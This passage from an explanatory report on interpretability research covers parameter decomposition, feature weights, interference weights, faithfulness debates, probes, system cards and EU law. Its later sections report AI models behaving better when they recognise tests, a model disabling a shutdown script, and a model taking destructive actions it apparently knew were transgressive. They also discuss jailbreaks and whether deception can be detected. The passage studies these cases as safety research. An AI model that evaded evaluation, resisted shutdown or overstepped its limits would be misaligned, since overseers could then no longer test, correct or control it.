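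*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) used a related method to split another toy network into ten parts and recover its known coefficients with an *r*² of 0.92.

The word "known" needs some care in a harder case, where a network with only 50 neurons computes *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each of 100 inputs. Both methods split the neurons' input weights into 100 components, one per input. For the output weights, the attribution-based method again found about 100 components, but the stochastic method found 50 that were always active together and so acted as a single unit.

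Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which answer to expect. They prefer the second because it reproduces each neuron's contribution more closely, and they attribute the first to a poor choice of *k*. But when they set β₃ too high, their own method also split the outgoing weights into roughly one component per input. The output error rose too, which is a useful warning, but the right setting might not be obvious in a network that nobody understands.

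### A whole language model

A decomposition can satisfy the basic requirements and still be useless. For every training input, someone could invent a component that produces the right answer on its own, and mark it as needed for that input only. One last component, never marked as needed, could make up the difference between the sum of the others and the original weights. The components would then add up exactly to the original weights and each input would need just one of them, but the decomposition would be a lookup table.

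In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use the lookup table example to explain why unneeded components must be removable in *any* combination. The lookup table fails this requirement because leaving in some of the components for other inputs would make the answer wrong. The same requirement should let researchers combine local explanations. If one set of components explains input A and another explains input B, the two sets together should give the right output on both.

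Random removal rarely finds the most damaging combinations, so the researchers added a search for them to the training. In a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, they found about 10,000 components in use, of which an average of 205 were needed at each word. When they varied the number of components allowed from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). The number of transcoder features, by contrast, grew roughly in line with dictionary size, as when a "maths" feature splits into "algebra" and "geometry".

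The decomposition also found computations that a circuit of attention heads would have split up. A head sets how much one position attends to another by comparing a *query* from the first with a *key* from the second. One query component and one key component, each spread across several heads, together made the model attend to recent words. Removing the query component sharply reduced this attention.

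The decomposition is still a rough substitute for the model. With only the needed components switched on, the loss was 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The original had passed 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The search for damaging combinations also succeeds. After 20 steps of searching, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. If the original had been certain of a word, this divergence would mean that the decomposition gave that word a probability of about 44%. The divergence was 3.8 after 80 steps (about 2%) and 40 after 320 steps (practically 0%).

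Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive every attack. Circuits that a model isn't using still add a little noise, which normally cancels out, but an attacker can make the total large by removing only the parts whose noise is negative. The researchers don't know how much robustness is enough for local explanations to combine correctly, so the method's main promise remains unproven.

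Researchers also use examples to interpret the components. A language model labelled the components from text where they were important, and it apparently missed that two query components mostly respond to a position near the start of the text. The researchers' diagrams of how components affect one another are again attribution graphs, which show how much one part influenced another but not the function that connects them.

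### Reading a feature from its weights

A sparse autoencoder feature also has weights, and they can show what it does without any activating text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare the direction a feature reads (its encoder) and the direction it writes (its decoder) with the weights of the surrounding model:

| Part of the feature | Compared with | What it suggests |
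|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Representations of input words | Which words activate the feature |
| Decoder | Weights that produce next-word scores | Which words the feature makes more likely |
| Decoder | Next layer's query weights | What the current position will look for |
| Decoder | Next layer's key weights | How much attention the position will attract |

The words that one feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes most include "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". This list describes the feature's effect on the output, whereas an ordinary label describes the passages where the feature is active. Neither can replace the other. The list, for example, doesn't show when the model produces words about trust.

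Liu and Deng found that 24% and 26% of features in the two Gemma models they tested promoted a coherent group of words. These percentages depend on cut-offs they set by inspection, and a feature that falls below them may still do something useful. For example, some features mainly steer attention in the next layer, which a label based on words could easily miss. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early features promoted a coherent group of words, but many recognised particular input words.

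Liu and Deng checked these readings by removing features. Removing a feature that promoted a coherent group of words changed the score of its top word more than removing a similar-sized comparison feature did, in 88–100% of pairs. They tested each feature on the text that activated it most strongly, so the result is good evidence that the predicted effect exists but weaker evidence about how much it matters on ordinary text.

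How strongly a feature activates can matter as much as its direction. For example, the "short" feature that absorbed "starts with S" would seem to have little to do with the letter S if we looked only at its weights.

### Connections that exist only on paper

The same problem affects the fixed weights between transcoder features, which Ameisen and colleagues call *virtual weights*. Many of the strongest connections they listed for a feature for naming a game led to features with no clear relation to games.

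This happens because models store more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Suppose three features lie in a plane, 120° apart, and the network only has to copy each one. Each feature then has a virtual weight of 1 to itself and −0.5 to the other two. If only the first is active, the outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. The network copies the feature correctly, but someone reading the weights might conclude that the features are meant to suppress one another.

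Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study networks of this kind and call such accidental connections *interference weights*. When they trained two copies of a network from different random starting points, the useful weights were positive in both, while the interference weights varied independently. Ignoring small weights doesn't remove the interference, because useful weights and interference weights can be the same size.

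Ameisen and colleagues therefore bring in data on which features are active together. For a source feature with activation *a* and a target with activation *b*, they multiply the virtual weight by

*average of (a · b) / average of b*

If the features are never active together, the result is 0, however large the virtual weight is. But this method can overcorrect. A virtual weight of only 0.1 becomes 1 if the source's activation is always 10 when the target is active. If the source always silences the target, the two are never active together, so a strong inhibitory connection scores 0.

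Their other solution was to study a narrow task. They took features active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit additions and found that most of the connections between them made sense. Features for particular numbers fed into features for partial results, such as a 6 plus a 9, and those fed into features for the sum. Unlike an attribution graph for 36 + 59, this picture covers many additions at once, but someone still had to choose addition as the task.

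*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measures how much of this interference a trained model contains. The model has one layer and 2.9 million weights, which expand into 331 million virtual weights between words, positions, features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the word fragment "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

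Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct next word by about 1%. Removing 85% raised it by 0.1. Most of the virtual weights can therefore be removed with little effect, but the remaining 15% still number about 50 million, 17 times as many as the original weights. Working out which weights had little effect also took about 537 million words and word fragments of training text.

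Large weights can mislead even when they aren't accidental. In the same model, one feature is strongly active only on line breaks, yet its largest direct inputs come from positions in the text. Those inputs are real, but an opposite signal arriving through attention roughly cancels their variation. Someone who read only the direct weights would conclude that the feature tracks position.

Filtering out interference weights gives a cleaner account of what a model does on ordinary text. Olah and colleagues think these weights are probably safe to ignore when studying alignment, but they aren't fully convinced. Interference may be one reason specially designed inputs can fool a model, and a filtered explanation would leave out those weights.

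### What counts as simple?

Parameter decomposition rules out some of the errors that transcoders make. Any combination of its components is a possible set of weights for the original network, so the explanation can't rely on a kind of computation the network couldn't perform. The decomposition also accounts for all the weights, because whatever the components miss goes into an explicit remainder, which training is meant to keep small.

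These constraints don't guarantee a single explanation. Suppose either of two components is enough to produce the answer, as either input is in max(1, 1). The method can't mark both as unnecessary, because removing both would change the answer. But it can mark either one as necessary and the other as unnecessary, and the penalty on importance favours this. A reader would then learn about only one of the two routes.

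The result also depends on how the method measures simplicity. A rank-one matrix looks simple but can do two unrelated jobs, one when its input is positive and another when it is negative. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this and added a penalty proportional to *n* · log₂(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of times the model needs a component in a batch of text. A component needed 8 times gets a penalty of about 25, while two components needed 4 times each get about 19 in total, so the formula favors splitting one component into two. The researchers chose it largely because it worked, and say that the field has no principled general measure of a component's simplicity.

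Even the assumption that a network's weights are the sum of its components may be wrong. In an example from Olah and colleagues, a network has to double two quantities, which it stores in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each quantity had its own component with a weight of 2, the sum would be 4, so the decomposition has to treat the two doublings as one component. That seems reasonable when the two doublings share the weight completely. But Olah and colleagues expect that computations often share weights only partly, and forcing such weights into a sum could produce components that match neither computation.

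## When is a partial explanation good enough?

A partial explanation is often enough for changing a model's behaviour or catching a known problem. It usually can't show that a problem is absent, because the problem may lie in whatever the explanation leaves out. Researchers disagree about whether a useful explanation has to follow the model's own steps.

### Does an explanation have to be faithful?

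Olah regards mechanistic faithfulness as central to interpretability research, because people can't otherwise trust an explanation on new inputs. Even so, Olah thinks faithfulness is probably a matter of degree in practice. Olah worries less about explanations that are only clumsy, such as one that uses many separate features to describe a single curved pattern. These take more work to understand, but what researchers learn from them is still true.

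In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) object to rejecting an explanation method as unfaithful because of one counterexample. Every method would fail that test, because an explanation loses information when it simplifies a model and so will be wrong about some inputs. They would rather measure how faithful a method is in different settings. It might work for judging film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some groups of similar inputs but not others.

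Their argument doesn't apply to every network. A network of two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value exactly, and an explanation that says it does so loses nothing. But nobody has an explanation like that for a large language model, so a graded standard is more realistic for those models.

An explanation's grade can also hide where its errors are. For example, the 26-head IOI circuit agrees with GPT-2 small on nearly all prompts but fails to reproduce most of the model's mistakes. Measuring faithfulness separately for different groups of inputs would reveal this only if one group consisted of the prompts the model gets wrong.

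### Judging explanations by what they are good for

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team judges explanations by their usefulness. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It now checks its work on *proxy tasks*, which can be measured on today's models and stand in for a goal that concerns future ones. In one such task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it.

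The team came to this view partly through its work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 trying to reconstruct models' activity more accurately with fewer features, without knowing how small the error had to be. It learned more from testing the prediction that classifiers built from these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and that prediction was mostly false. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

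One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that its approach could steer people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of full understanding. It compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can give a misleading picture. It also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail. As evidence of progress, it cites language models trained to have few connections, in which about half a dozen neurons and attention channels can explain a behaviour roughly as complex as the IOI task. The IOI circuit has over two dozen heads with 64 channels each. The essay acknowledges that the comparison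 is harder because researchers built these models to be easier to interpret, and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests.

Relying on usefulness is also risky, because a false explanation can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, because they would distrust the answers explained by punctuation, but every explanation would be false. Some of the DeepMind team's tasks are harder to pass by accident, because they require researchers to predict what a particular change to the prompt or the model will do.

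### Changing a model

The DeepMind team's main example is an experiment by Anthropic researchers on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because it had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. The researchers compared its internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. Their understanding of the model was very incomplete, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

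Similar methods can affect what a model learns. In a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, every training example contained a misleading cue. During training, they removed directions associated with the unwanted concept from the model's activity, which could stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data.

To control a model with an intervention, people need to know that it has the effect they want and does little harm elsewhere. They can measure both without a full explanation. Even a dormant direction, which the model doesn't normally use, might be good enough for this purpose.

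But the Sonnet experiment was also meant to reveal something about the model, which requires a fuller explanation. The model may have behaved worse because it no longer suspected a test, or because the intervention disrupted something else. The DeepMind team considers telling these causes apart a core difficulty. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't lead it to attempt blackmail in the test scenario. The 8% figure therefore shows that the original 0% was not reassuring, but it is weaker evidence of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

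### Detecting a known problem

A *probe* is a simple classifier that detects something specific in a model's internal activity, such as signs of a dangerous request. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really simple, really boring technique" that works. Users need to know how many problems a probe catches and how many false alarms it raises on the inputs they care about, but not how the model uses the information the probe detects.

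A probe can be useful even if it misses some cases. Suppose it misses 10% of dangerous requests, and a second check that reads the model's written reasoning also misses 10%. Only 1% of those requests get past both checks if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do if both miss the same ones. An explanation of why each check fails could help people choose checks with different weaknesses.

The test examples also have to resemble the real problem. The DeepMind team warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by recognising only explicit statements such as "I should lie now", yet miss strategic deception. Feature absorption could cause similar misses.

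Sometimes people can diagnose a problem without looking inside the model. The DeepMind team studied a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. This result strongly supports their explanation of the behaviour in that test, but it doesn't show that the model would accept shutdown in every other situation.

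### Showing that a problem is absent

One example is enough to show that a model lies, but showing that it never lies means ruling out lies on every possible input. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar point about *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. People can now discover them only by trying them, but he hopes that looking inside models might let developers block them all systematically.

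Nobody can check every input, but Olah (2023) suggests in *Interpretability Dreams* that researchers might be able to check a complete set of a model's features instead. The set would have to be complete because a missing feature could be the one involved in lying. Researchers would also have to know how the features combine, since harmless features can produce harmful behaviour together. Olah calls the idea "vague, highly speculative".

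In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda asks whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. Nanda once thought interpretability could realistically lead to highly reliable safeguards, but now doubts that either current interpretability methods or tests of behaviour can provide them for AI far more capable than people.

A commenter suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and throw away the rest. Mechanistic faithfulness, or whether the substitute works the same way as the original, would then no longer matter, because people would use the substitute instead. But the substitute would have to perform well enough to be worth using. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of a small language model, for example, performed noticeably worse than the original.

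Nanda replied that people might not really understand the 99.9%, because the exact strengths of a substitute's features could carry information that their labels leave out, and many pieces that make sense individually could have unexpected effects together. Another commenter thought that existing explanations accounted for at most 20–50% of even the small parts of models they were meant to explain.

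A claim that a model lacks something is easier to support when the claim is narrower. Researchers can show that a feature made no difference to one answer by removing it, as long as they check that no other part of the model took over its role. Compact proofs can cover every input, but so far they have worked mostly for small networks on simple tasks. Neither method is close to showing that a large language model will never deceive anyone.

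### Internal evidence in safety assessments

AI companies publish *system cards*, which describe a model's abilities and the results of its safety tests. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had experimented with interpretability methods as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". These included attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

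The blogger TheZvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the card's report that Anthropic found "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior" when it suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. The model became more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, but most other tests showed little effect. Anthropic concluded that the model might, to some extent, be more likely to help with misuse in real life than the tests suggested.

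Another explanation in the card was that asking whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would do the same with real requests, and suppressing that process would make it look less safe than it is. TheZvi thought it shouldn't be too difficult to find out which explanation was right. The intervention also seemed to have more effect on whether the model mentioned being tested than on whether it internally recognised a test. The small effects on other behaviour therefore don't show that the model would behave the same way if it really believed no one was testing it.

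In a June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. It added that its interpretability analyses "indicate" that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This is a claim about something the researchers found, so it doesn't require a complete explanation of the model, but it does depend on whether they interpreted the internal activity correctly. Even if they did, the model might have represented an action as wrong without that representation affecting what it did.

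In a corrected version of the June card, Anthropic described the alignment risk as "very low". In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, rather than to a new finding about their internal mechanisms.

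### What the EU requires companies to explain

The EU's AI Act requires companies to document high-risk AI systems, including many that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Annex IV requires the documents to describe the system's general logic, its main design choices and what it is designed to optimise. They must also cover its accuracy, its limitations and the measures needed to help people interpret its outputs. Annex IV does not specifically require an analysis of circuits or features.

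A company could still use circuits to support its description of how a system works, but Mahale's study shows that such a description can change with the settings of the analysis. A regulator would need to see those settings and check whether other reasonable ones led to the same description.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must give a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

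The article sets no test for whether the explanation is faithful. An organisation might use SHAP scores, for example, although these can assign importance to an input that had no effect on the decision.

An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the documentation duty to 2 December 2027 for systems used for purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws. The date for Article 86 is less clear. Article 86 is in a part of the Act that generally applied from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment also postponed the rules for classifying them, so people may be unable to rely on this right until December 2027.

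### A checklist for claims about circuits

Lan and colleagues propose guidelines for auditing interpretability research. Several of their checks could catch failures that researchers have already documented:

| What an auditor should check | A failure this could catch |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers test the explanation on altered inputs and new kinds of data? | A simplified bracket model that failed on new patterns |
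| Did they use random or complete samples and report failures? | A circuit that left out most of the model's mistakes |
| Did they try the method on a random model or scrambled labels? | High-scoring feature labels for an untrained network |
| Did they change the model as well as observe it? | Well-labelled neurons with little effect on the answer |
| For patching, did they try several sets of prompts? | A circuit that worked for only one variant of a task |
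| For a feature, did they check how many relevant examples activate it? | A "starts with S" feature that is inactive on "short" |

For circuits, Lan and colleagues also recommend testing whether every part is necessary. If *F*(*C*) measures how much the circuit *C* differs from the full model, then removing any part *k* should increase the difference:

*F(C without k) > F(C)*

Testing parts one at a time can help remove irrelevant ones, but it can also reject parts that have backups, and an auditor who removed all of those would break the circuit. So it is better to test groups of parts as well, as Wang and colleagues did with the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit.

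The checklist might have helped with the dispute over how networks learn to multiply permutations. An earlier control test could have shown how little Stander and colleagues' experiments did to confirm the coset explanation. But if two circuits both pass every check, the checklist can't distinguish between them.

Lan and colleagues warn against treating a completed checklist as proof that a study is right. They propose an online platform where researchers can post replications and failed experiments and revise the guidelines as they learn more. Auditors would also trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. Lan and colleagues say that nobody should adopt or trust the system until researchers have tested it in practice.
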